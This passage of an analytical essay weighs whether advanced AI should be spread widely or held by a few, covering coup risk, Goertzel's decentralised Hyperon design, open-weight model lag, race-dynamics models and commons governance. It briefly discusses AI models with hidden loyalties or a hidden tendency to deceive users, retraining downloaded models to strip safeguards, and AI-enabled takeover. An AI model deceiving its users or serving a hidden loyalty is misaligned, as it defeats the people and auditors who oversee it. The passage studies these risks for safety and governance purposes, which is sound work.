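Spreading AI widely is a good defence against someone using sole access to seize power, because other people would have similar tools for detecting and resisting the attempt. It also helps somewhat against hidden loyalties in a model, if outsiders can test it. But it doesn't stop a head of state from seizing power with obedient machines, and open weights could make that easier. A junta can retrain a downloaded model to obey, whereas a company that runs its model on its own computers can refuse to help.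 Rebels with the same model would still lack the army's robots and data centres.

The Forethought report therefore recommends that several institutions that can check one another share access to the most advanced capabilities, rather than everyone having access. It also recommends that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups and let auditors look for hidden loyalties.

Preventing such a coup would matter at least as much to future people as to living ones. Many past dictatorships ended when the dictator died or the army changed sides. A regime whose soldiers and officials were all AI might not end in either of these ways, and people born under it two centuries later would have had no chance to resist the coup.

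### Goertzel's seven hinges

The most developed recent version of the case also comes from Goertzel, who has spent years building the kind of system he recommends. His AI framework, Hyperon, combines neural networks with logical reasoning and with programs that improve by a process like evolution. It is designed to run on SingularityNET and ASI Chain, networks of computers with no central owner. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (2026), Goertzel argued that this design offers the best chance of surviving recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one.

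Goertzel was responding to Anthropic, which wants the world to be able to slow or pause AI development, and OpenAI, which wants the United States to stay ahead and defensive abilities to grow faster than offensive ones. He thinks each company treats one way of influencing the outcome as if it were the only one that mattered. His own target, which he calls "acatastrophe", is lower than that of most people who write about AI safety. He thinks an AI need not share all human values, as long as it never does anything horrible to humanity.

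Whether open or closed development is more likely to achieve it depends, in his view, on seven conditions, which he calls hinges.

| Hinge | What it asks | Goertzel's answer for his own design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chokepoint | Does AGI need a giant data centre that governments can find and limit? | No. Hyperon can run on scattered, ordinary computers, so nobody can enforce a pause. |
| Observability | Can people see what an AI is doing, and whether it has rewritten itself? | Yes, better than with neural networks alone, because people can read its reasoning and its programs. |
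| Takeoff | Will self-improvement be gradual or sudden? | Nobody knows, but people can follow small, readable improvements as they happen. |
| Forkability | Can someone take a copy and use it alone? | They can copy the code, but not the network that makes it powerful. |
| Lead-scaling | Does the shared network stay ahead of small breakaway groups? | Yes. More participants make it improve faster. |
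| Offence–defence | Does an early lead help attackers or defenders more? | Many watchers can find and repair damage quickly, but not in every field. |
| Stewardship | Do the people in charge want what is good for everyone, and are they competent? | The participants' mixed aims are closer to the general good than profit or national power. |

The argument is that if AGI can run on ordinary computers, no government can contain it, so the only choice left is what kind of distributed AI to have. Ordinary open-weight models would be a bad kind, because anyone can download one, train away its safeguards and use it alone. In Goertzel's network, someone who left with a copy would lose access to the shared knowledge, the other AI agents and the reputation system that made it useful. The network would keep improving and stay ahead of people who left, and its many members would contain any damage those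 people caused. Limits on what the members can collectively decide would stop the network from becoming tyrannical.

Goertzel says that decentralisation is not automatically safe. An attacker might need an advantage in only one field. He gives the example of terrorists designing a lethal virus using an AI a tenth as intelligent as the network. A determined state might also rebuild the network's advantages for itself. He sees no solution yet to the problem that the richest participants could capture the network, for instance through votes weighted by financial stake.

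Much of the argument depends on AGI not needing giant data centres. If it does need them, governments can find and limit them, and Goertzel accepts that keeping AI closed would then be a real option. The chokepoint answer depends directly on this assumption. The answers on forkability and lead-scaling do too, because the network stays ahead only if having many participants matters more than having a lot of hardware. Otherwise, a company that copied the open code and ran it on a thousand times as many chips might overtake everyone else. Readable reasoning would be useful whether or not AGI needs giant data centres.

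He also treats the lack of a chokepoint partly as a fact about the world and partly as something his own project will bring about. If Hyperon succeeded, it would take away everyone's ability to pause, including people who think they may need to. He counts this drawback as a reason to prefer Hyperon. He has not yet produced AGI, and offers only his growing optimism that his team will soon outperform the big companies' models in important practical ways.

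He also seems too confident in quick, open repairs, because publishing a fix can show attackers where the flaw is. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in its list of findings *Open-weight models* that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them.

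Finally, the design would produce a single dominant network, which seems to conflict with the idea that many independent AIs should check one another. If breakaway groups can never catch up, the network has no serious rivals, and the outcome depends on how its members govern it.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Even if Hyperon fails, powerful AI may spread through open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI, scored 337 on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, by then led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

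Other measures mostly show a longer lag. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability between January and May 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking and computer security. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not, so the private ones are probably the better guide. All these figures leave out stronger models that the companies have not released.

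The gap in security skills between leading open-weight models and frontier models may have been narrowing. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, puts the gap at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

A few months of restricted access can matter a lot. Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders at first, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that those defenders found more than 10,000 security holes in important software. Five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 offered similar abilities to anyone. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and has an interest in showing that restriction works. For those five months,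 one company decided who could defend themselves. Advocates of many holders object to that kind of power, though Anthropic seems to have used it well in this case.

The lag would matter more if AI began to improve itself quickly. If progress became ten times faster, a group three months behind would be missing 30 months of progress at today's pace. Open models that stayed three months behind could then be far too weak to check the leaders.

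Most people also can't run the best open models at home. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which would need about 550 gigabytes of memory even at half a byte each. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics chip trailed the best AI by up to a year. The larger models spread power mainly among companies, universities and governments that can pay for the hardware. They also come from a handful of developers, who could stop publishing them at any time.

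### Training without a giant data centre

Holders would be more independent if they could train strong models themselves. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains why that has been hard without a large company. The chips in a training run exchange huge amounts of information, so developers put them in one place with very fast connections. Governments can easily find such places. Newer methods need far less communication, so volunteers can train a model together over the internet.

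Training a model takes roughly 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses at a time and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training data. The table compares four training runs with the 10²⁵ operations at which Sanders's bill starts to count a model.

| Model | Who supplied the computers | *N* | *D* | Operations | Share of 10²⁵ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
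| Pluralis-8B | 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer chips | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 0.3% |
| INTELLECT-1 | Approved participants around the world | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 0.6% |
| Covenant-72B | Anyone who wanted to join | 72 billion | about 1 trillion (assumed) | 4.3 × 10²³ | 4% |
| Marin's largest | A foundation that donated computing | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 25% |

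*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes its model as much larger than earlier ones trained on computers scattered around the world, and competitive with models of similar size trained in ordinary data centres. That is impressive for strangers using normal internet connections, but Marin's model took about six times as much computation. Marin is open to inspection, but its team needed a gift from the family foundation of Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, so it is hardly independent of the industry's richest people.

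Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that the computation used in decentralised training is growing about twentyfold a year. At that rate, a successor to Covenant-72B would pass 10²⁵ operations in a little over a year. Epoch AI thinks the method could technically work even for the largest models, but doubts that its users will gather enough computers to match the leading companies this decade. Those companies can use the same methods to link their own data centres, so better decentralised training won't necessarily decentralise control.

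Pluralis-8B tests something close to Goertzel's idea of an AI that nobody can take away. *Agora* (2026) reports that during the 40-day run each machine handled only part of the model, so no participant ever had all the parameters. A thief could still try to collect the parts one by one. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes changing the parts over time so that pieces taken at different moments don't fit together. In one test, joining them required at least about 80 percent of the computing needed to train from scratch.

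This protection makes the model less open. If nobody can get the whole model, outsiders can't download it to search for flaws, and dissatisfied members can't leave with a copy. The freedom to leave with a copy is one of the main checks on the leaders of an open-source project.

### Many copies of one mistake

Because so few developers can train the strongest models, thousands of independent holders may all be running copies of the same two or three. Bostrom objects that AIs copied from one template may share the same flaw. If the template has a hidden tendency to deceive its users, all the copies have it, and none of them is a reliable check on the others.

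Advocates can reply that AI systems should differ in design as well as ownership. Goertzel's mixture of logic and neural networks would probably fail in different ways from an ordinary language model. This is a good reply, but most of today's leading models are alike despite their different brands, because their developers use similar neural networks and much of the same web text, and some train their models on a rival's output.

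Suppose there are 100 equally powerful AIs, and each design has an independent 5 percent chance of a dangerous flaw. On average, five of the AIs will be flawed however many designs there are, but with fewer designs, each flaw affects more AIs at once.

| Designs behind the 100 AIs | Chance that at least one AI is flawed | Chance that most are flawed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 design, 100 copies | 5% | 5% |
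| 5 designs, 20 copies each | 23% | 0.1% |
| 100 designs | 99% | practically zero |

With more designs, flawed AIs are very unlikely to outnumber sound ones, but it is more likely that at least one AI is flawed. This is much safer if the harm is reversible, because 95 sound AIs can repair the damage done by five flawed ones. But if a single flawed AI could release a virus that ends civilisation, moving from one design to 100 would be far more dangerous. It would raise the chance of having such an AI from 5 percent to 99 percent, and future people would have the most to lose.

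## The case for keeping advanced AI in few hands

Advocates of keeping advanced AI in few hands argue that if a single AI could do irreparable harm, everyone who holds one adds to the danger, even if most of them behave well. They also argue that a developer with few rivals has more freedom to be careful. Neither argument depends on the few being wise or good, although some advocates think they would be.

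### Losing the option to stop

Close competition can leave a leading developer unable to pause for safety work. Bostrom gives the example of safety work that takes six months after everything else is ready. That work may be impossible to do earlier, because part of the method for controlling an AI could depend on the details of the finished system. In that case, even a developer that had prepared responsibly for years would have to pause at the end, when pausing would hurt it most.

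Competition also prevents developers from choosing a safer but slower AI. If safety precautions made an AI run a hundred times slower, a developer with a long lead could accept that for a while and use the time to find a faster safe design or negotiate a worldwide ban on unsafe ones. A developer only a few weeks ahead would lose its lead to a competitor running the AI without those precautions.

A developer with a lead can therefore use that time to work on safety. The best public closed model is about three months ahead of the best open-weight one, which would be enough time for half of the work in Bostrom's example. The companies' unreleased models may give them a longer lead over open developers, but the companies also have to worry about each other.

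The winner of an AI race may also be the developer that cares least about safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on AGI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those programmes could afford to compete at today's prices, so there are far fewer than 72 serious rivals. Publishing the best designs would bring some of the others back into the race.

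However, whether secrecy or openness favours the few depends on what holds developers back. If it is computing power, Bostrom expects open designs to give most influence to governments and companies that are already rich. If it is one missing idea, open designs could let a tiny group win, because the group would need to add only that idea to what everyone else had published.

### A model of the race

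*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this reasoning into a game in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

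A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, all the teams choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *es*, so the team gains *εes*/*µ*. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that exceeds 1. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

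With *µ* and *e* both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams, 80 percent with five and 90 percent with ten, which is a clear argument for having few developers. But enmity and the number of teams enter the formula only as a product, so making rivals mind less about losing reduces the danger as much as cutting their number by the same proportion. Ten teams with an enmity of 0.2 are as dangerous as two with an enmity of 1, and five teams with an enmity of 0.2 take full precautions.

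Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know more. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/*k*, up to a maximum of 1, where *k* = *en* − *e* + 1. Weak teams therefore take the most risk. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team wins and sets its safety level at Δ/*e*, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. It therefore reduces safety only when the second team is close behind.

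The table applies their formulas to two settings. In the first, a team can make up for any lack of skill by dropping all its precautions. In the second, doing so makes up for a gap of at most a fifth of the full range of skill, and the rivals dislike each other less.

| Setting | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
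| *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| | 10 | 90% | 91% | 91% |
| *µ* = 5, *e* = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |
| | 10 | 0% | 17% | 38% |

Adding teams does not always raise the risk. In the second setting, uninformed teams stay perfectly safe with up to ten teams. When teams know only their own capability, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to a little over 1 percent with four or five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

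That exception disappears as more teams join. As long as *µ* is at least *k*, the chance of disaster is *k*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ), and *k* rises with each new team. With ten teams, *k* exceeds *µ*, so even the strongest possible team cuts corners a little, and the risk is 17 percent. The model therefore supports having few developers rather than many, but not always two rather than five.

It also leaves out what the winner does with an AI that works. A team that builds a safe AI and uses it to rule the world scores 1, the same as a team that shares the benefits with everyone. The result applies only to the control problem, and having fewer teams could make the political problem worse.

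### Why a few developers may still race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a firm that dropped out would still suffer if another firm caused a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

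They also find that, below the critical size, giving each firm more resources makes a catastrophe less likely, because firms spend some of the extra on safety. This complicates the case for limiting every developer's computing power, since it could be safer to limit the number of firms and give each one ample resources.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on the race. In this model the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. A lab that slows down gives safety research more time, but it gets its rewards later and may lose a commercial prize to a rival. It accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the danger by more than a certain hurdle:

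hurdle = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount later rewards, *κ* is how much arriving early improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake. If *r* is 0.25 percent, *κ* is 0.075 and *π* is 0.5, the hurdle is 5 percent a month with two labs, about 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. If the labs decided together, it would be 0.25 percent, because together they would bear all the danger and one of them would win the prize anyway.

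These percentages rest on assumptions and are not forecasts. The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets *κ* so that three racing labs spend half their computing power on research. The comparisons are more informative, and they only partly support keeping AI in few hands. Going from three labs to two reduces the risk by 22 percentage points. Keeping all three and holding them to the pace that is best for them as a group reduces it by 69 points, to 6 percent. At that pace, they would take 69 months to do work that racing labs finish in 18.

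Having few labs is therefore useful mainly if it helps them agree on how fast to develop AI. They have made modest progress so far. In September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, joined a voluntary White House accord on superintelligence. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit the speed of development. Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before because each lab still gains as much from speeding up.

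Gan also finds that open source could slow the race, which seems to contradict Bostrom. If every lab published every finding immediately, none could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying. Bostrom considers openness that narrows the gap between rivals but still lets one pull ahead. Actual releases are closer to what Bostrom describes, because they come late, leave out private research and reach foreign competitors.

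Even two developers may race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can each speed up or pause at any time. If the danger is high enough, they can settle into a pattern in which the leader waits for safety research to catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, both this pattern and an all-out race are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Gan notes that in a similar model by Fudenberg and Koh, hidden capabilities make such restraint harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues found nearly the opposite about information, probably because a firm that wants to cooperate needs to know that its rival isn't cheating.

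Self-interest might be enough to stop two countries from racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assumes that a country that races and wins avoids catastrophe 85 percent of the time, while one that pauses is safe. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe is worth 0. If two equally strong countries both pause, each has an expected payoff of 1 − 0.5*W*.

If racing alone raised a country's chance of winning to 60 percent, the expected value of racing would be 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × (1 − *W*), or 0.91 − 0.4*W*, which is better than pausing only if *W* is above 0.9. If racing raised the chance to 80 percent, it would be better than pausing whenever *W* was above 0.4. So countries have good reason to pause if coming second is tolerable, or if racing improves their chance of winning only a little.

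In the 60 percent case, a country whose rival is already racing does better by racing too if *W* is above about 0.71. Trust also matters when *W* is between 0.71 and 0.9, because each country will then pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects the other to race. Two countries can inspect each other more easily than fifty can, which is an advantage of keeping advanced AI in few hands.

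### One Western project or several

The most direct way to have fewer developers would be to merge the leading Western ones into a single project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines whether this would reduce racing. A merger would reduce racing among Western companies, though perhaps by less than it seems, because teams inside one project can compete too and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also improves safety in some ways, since companies look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible.

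The effect on racing with China is much less clear. Pooling Western computing power could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for a pause. But China might respond by merging its own projects or trying harder to steal the technology. A large government project could also be slower and less inventive. And if the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, it would find it hard to pause just before winning.

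In the race model, having fewer developers reduces racing only if the remaining ones are not much more hostile to each other, so a merger could backfire. With *µ* at 1 and no information, five companies with an enmity of 0.2 take full precautions. If a merger left two national projects with an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster would be 50 percent. Companies care a great deal about beating each other, so 0.2 may be too low for them, but governments that think the loser will be at the winner's mercy probably care more.

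Concentrating development in a single project could also either improve or weaken security. A single project could afford better protection and would have fewer separate systems to defend, but it would also be a more tempting target. Forethought points out that a big enough project might have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller ones.

The main drawback of merging AI companies into a single project is that it concentrates power. Companies that compete have to sell their best systems to stay in business, so the rest of the world gets to use them. They also employ experts who could expose a rival's wrongdoing. A single project could keep its best AI to itself, and its close ties to the government would make an AI-enabled coup easier. Rules could require it to share its models and accept outside checks, but a government can repeal rules more easily than a company can ignore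 its competitors.

Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, though it is very unsure. That guess depends partly on its estimate that the chance of a disaster from AI with the wrong goals is below 10 percent. Someone who put the chance at 50 percent could accept nearly all of Forethought's reasoning and still favour a merger that made a pause more likely.

### A thousand holders

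Misuse of powerful AI is a danger for as long as people have it, whereas racing is a danger only while developers are building it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never use one, but a few would, out of hatred, delusion or even curiosity. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if they would lose a great deal themselves. If enough people have the means to do it, some of them will belong to this group.

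*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) gives a formula for how the risk of catastrophe grows with the number of holders of a dangerous technology. If *n* holders each have a yearly chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, and act independently, the chance that none does so in a year is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 1,000 holders with a chance of 0.1 percent each, that is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 percent a year.

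| Case | Chance in one year | Chance in 25 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 holders, independent, no defences | 63% | practically certain |
| Defences stop 90% of attempts | 10% | 92% |
| Defences stop 99% of attempts | 1% | 22% |
| Ten holders, no defences | 1% | 22% |
| 1,000 holders in ten blocs, each acting as one | 1% | 22% |
| 1,000 holders, each at 0.2% in tense years and zero in calm ones | 43% | practically certain |

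Stopping 99 percent of attempts reduces the risk as much as cutting the number of holders from 1,000 to ten. Advocates of defensive technology and advocates of few holders propose different ways to reduce the same risk, and doing both would be much safer than doing only one. With ten holders and such defences, the risk would be about 0.25 percent over 25 years.

Correlated behaviour reduces the risk of at least one catastrophe because dangerous decisions cluster in the same years. In the last row, tense and calm years are equally common, so each holder's average chance is still 0.1 percent a year, but half the years are safe. This helps little over 25 years, because many of them will be tense. Correlation can also make further catastrophes more likely, if the first attack leaves survivors and inspires imitators.

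Either remedy alone lowers the yearly risk but does not make the long run safe. Ten holders over a century have as many chances to cause a catastrophe as 1,000 holders in one year, so the total risk is again 63 percent. People alive today might accept a 1 percent yearly risk, but people born late in the century would need it to be far lower.

The 0.1 percent figure is invented, and the result is very sensitive to it. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) assumes that each actor able to cause a civilisation-ending plague has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year. About 180,000 scientists have published at least five papers on genetic techniques. If all of them could make such a plague, civilisation would have an even chance of lasting 3.8 years. If the attack needed so much money that only 2,755 organisations could attempt it, civilisation would have an even chance of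 lasting 251 years. AI that did the work of a skilled laboratory team would move the world from the 251-year case towards the 3.8-year case.

Whether defences can stop 99 percent of attempts depends on the kind of attack. Police drones might shoot down an assassin's drone within seconds. A plague is harder to stop, even for defenders with strong AI, because somebody must notice it, identify it, develop a remedy, make billions of doses and persuade people to take them before it has spread too far. Sotos adds that attackers can move on to a new weapon each time defenders learn to stop the last one. Defences therefore have to work against every kind of weapon that could end civilisation.

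The calculation also assumes that a member of a small group is no more dangerous than a member of a large one. This is reasonable if the danger comes from madness, which is rare, but not if it comes from ordinary ambition or fear. Bostrom observes that a handful of leaders able to launch a nuclear first strike would not be alarming if only one in a million would do it. They become alarming when striking first is the sensible way to avoid being struck. Ten governments racing for superintelligence could each pose a much greater risk than 0.1 percent a year.

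Many people can use a technology that only a few organizations control. Bostrom suggests that governments could have a small number of closely monitored providers make DNA for customers, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. AI companies already sell access to their models this way. Their customers get most of the benefits, while the company can refuse dangerous requests and cut off people who make them. The company can also refuse requests for worse reasons, and customers cannot overrule it.

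### Would absolute power improve the person who held it?

Some advocates go further and defend control by one person. One argument, from online debate in 2026, is that secure power would make its holder better. On this view, most people wish others more good than harm, and past rulers did terrible things mainly because they feared being overthrown, competed for wealth, or believed officials who lied to them. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would be safe, extremely rich and well informed. The ruler could make everyone else prosperous at almost no personal cost, and would have centuries to listen to criticism and grow wiser.

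The argument's proponent guesses that the chance of a good or very good outcome is 90 to 99 percent and the chance of a very bad one is 1 to 10 percent, but admits to great uncertainty. The argument applies only to future AI that can rapidly improve itself or invent new weapons, and its proponent thinks that spreading today's open-weight models probably makes the world safer. The proponent would prefer to slow or pause development, and recommends one ruler only as the least bad choice if that fails.

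A critic in the same debate replies that people with more power over others have usually treated them worse. King Leopold II of Belgium was a fairly good ruler to the Belgians, who could restrain him, but a monstrous one to the Congolese, who couldn't. Leopold exploited the Congolese out of greed for rubber, but a ruler who needed no one's labour might be no kinder. The United States didn't need Native Americans' labour, and drove them off their land. The critic also doubts that the ruler would want an honest adviser, because rulers like to hear that they are right and would choose an AI that told them so.

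Leopold is a better example than most because he ruled both Belgium and the Congo, so his character can't explain the difference in how he ruled them. But he also had much more to gain by exploiting the Congo, so the case doesn't separate the effect of power from that of greed. The abuse ended after campaigners abroad exposed it and Belgium took the colony away from him in 1908. A ruler with absolute power would have no foreign critics strong enough to force such a change.

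Neither side has evidence about absolute power, because nobody has ever had it. Optimists have to rely on psychology, especially the observation that people tend to behave better when they feel safe and satisfied, but the people observed live among equals and face consequences when they behave badly. Critics draw on the history of rulers, all of whom could be overthrown. That history seems more relevant because it concerns people with great power over others, but it doesn't justify much confidence about how a ruler who needs nothing and lives for centuries would behave.

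The optimist's own figures are also a reason not to trust a single ruler. A 1 to 10 percent chance of a very bad, irreversible outcome is enormous, since every later generation would have to live with it. A small council would be much safer on the same assumptions. If each of five members has an independent 5 percent chance of being a monster, the chance that monsters form a majority is about 0.1 percent. In practice the chances would not be independent, because ruthless people tend to choose ruthless allies. Even so, the optimist agrees that a small cooperative group would probably be safer than one person, so the case for concentrating control supports a few holders rather than one.

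### A world authority of many wills or of few

Fears of racing and misuse lead some people to want a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world with one highest decision-making body that can solve global coordination problems. Such a body could order a worldwide pause or stop anyone from building a doomsday weapon. A singleton need not be a dictatorship. It could be a world federation in which everyone votes or a treaty organisation strong enough to enforce its decisions, but it could also be one person with an obedient superintelligence.

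How many people's wishes count is a separate question from whether anybody can make a decision that binds everyone. A few people could also control advanced AI without forming a singleton. Five dictators with an AI each would not be a singleton unless they could settle their disputes, and they would combine the misuse of power with the danger of war.

| | Wishes of many count | Wishes of few count |
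| --- | --- | --- |
| One body can bind everyone | Democratic world federation | World dictator |
| No body can bind everyone | Thousands of independent holders | A few rival dictators |

Most of the arguments for few holders are really arguments for the top row. They show that somebody must be able to stop a race or a dangerous project, and having few developers is one way to achieve this. Bostrom thinks a few initial holders might find it easier than many would to set up a body with that power. But the few might instead decide to keep the power for themselves. Someone who fears both dictators and doomsday weapons can therefore consistently want few developers now and a body answerable to everyone later, but would need some way to make the developers give up their power.

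A singleton could also protect future minds that no one who controls advanced AI today has much reason to care about. If owners can copy digital workers cheaply, Bostrom expects competition to make them create more until the last one earns only what it costs to run. Vast numbers of these workers might then live at the edge of subsistence, and they might be able to suffer. A country that protected them would lose business to countries that didn't. A worldwide rule could prevent this, whether many people or few had made it. But a dictator could just as easily make the suffering permanent, whereas rival countries might eventually have corrected the mistake.

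## The case that rules matter more than the number of owners

Some people think the number of owners matters less than the rules they follow, such as who may use a shared resource and what happens to anyone who takes too much. They reason that even two AI developers can race each other recklessly, while a whole valley of farmers can share a river for centuries. Most of the evidence comes from pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals, where groups have tried many rules for long enough to learn which ones last.

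### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's reply

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin imagined a pasture open to every herder. A herder who adds a cow keeps all the milk, but everyone shares the damage from overgrazing. Each herder therefore keeps adding cows until the grass is gone, which Hardin called the tragedy of the commons.

Suppose *n* herders share a pasture, and an extra cow is worth 1 to its owner but eats grass worth 3 to the group. The owner's share of that loss is only 3/*n*, so adding the cow leaves the owner 1 − 3/*n* better off. With ten herders the gain is 0.7, so all ten add a cow. Each then gains 1 in milk but loses 3 in grass, and ends up 2 worse off.

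One or two herders would stop adding cows without any rules, because the gain is negative when *n* is below 3. This is a small-scale version of the argument for few owners. But fines would work too. If the group catches a fraction *q* of offenders and fines each of them *F*, a herder gains from adding a cow only when 1 − 3/*n* is more than *qF*. Ten herders who catch one offender in four need a fine above 2.8, and a million herders need a fine of about 4. So the temptation to cheat hardly grows once there are a few dozen owners. The harder problem in a big group is to keep catching one offender in four.

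Hardin thought only government control or private property could save a commons in the long run. Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003), in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, reply that he wrongly assumed users couldn't make rules for themselves. Many groups had made such rules, including herders on the kind of commons he described.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize for this work, spent years comparing groups that had sustained a shared resource with groups that had ruined one. She first looked for specific rules that all the successful groups used, but the rules varied so much that she gave up. She then looked for general features that the successful sets of rules shared, and listed eight of them, which she called design principles, in her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*.

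None of this shows that shared ownership is better than other kinds. Dietz and colleagues report that forests have done well in some places and badly in others under government, private and community ownership alike. They also compare two fisheries in Maine. Lobster fishers helped shape the state's rules and mostly obey them. Officials imposed the rules for cod and other groundfish, using models that the fishers didn't believe, and fishers obeyed those rules much less. The lobster rules probably saved that fishery from destruction, although they don't explain why catches rose so sharply after 1986.

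### What the eight principles would require of a shared AI

| Principle | On a natural commons | For a shared AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may fish, and where | A list of who may use the AI and vote on it, and of which models and data centres the rules cover |
| Rules that fit local conditions, with benefits in proportion to contributions | Farmers who irrigate more land do more work on the canal | Different rules for a hospital and a school; heavy users pay more towards computing and safety tests |
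| A say in the rules | Most people whom the rules affect can help change them | Members vote on what the AI should refuse to do and when to upgrade it |
| Monitoring | Guards who answer to the users watch the forest and the people in it | Auditors whom the members can dismiss check how people use the AI and how the model behaves |
| Graduated sanctions | A scolding first, then a fine, then a bigger fine | A warning first, then limited access, then expulsion |
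| Cheap ways to settle disputes | A village meeting or local court | A panel that decides within days whether, say, a suspension was fair |
| A right to organise | The government lets the group make its own rules | National law recognises the group's authority over its AI |
| Nested layers | Canal groups belong to a larger body for the whole river | Local groups decide on everyday use, and national and international bodies deal with wider dangers |

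Some of these would be fairly easy to set up. AI companies already suspend customers who break their rules, and a cooperative could do the same. A small community can also have clear boundaries, like the Māori broadcaster that trained a language model on its own community's recordings. *AI as commons* (Kostakis and Tympas, 2025) presents the broadcaster as an example for others to follow.

Kostakis and Tympas want AI to be both open source and democratically controlled, but these aims conflict. If a group publishes its model, anyone it expels can keep using a downloaded copy. The group can then enforce its boundaries and penalties only on its own computers. Some of Ostrom's critics think she drew boundaries too rigidly, because herders in the Sahel, for example, negotiate access to overlapping areas as they go. But even these critics mostly don't want a resource that anyone can use without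 permission.

Graduated sanctions also work only if the group can survive a first offence. A fisher who takes too many lobsters can be let off with a warning because the lobster population can recover. Someone who uses AI to start a plague may leave no one able to punish a second offence. The group would have to prevent even the first offence of this kind by restricting what members can do before they have done anything wrong.

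### Many centres of decision

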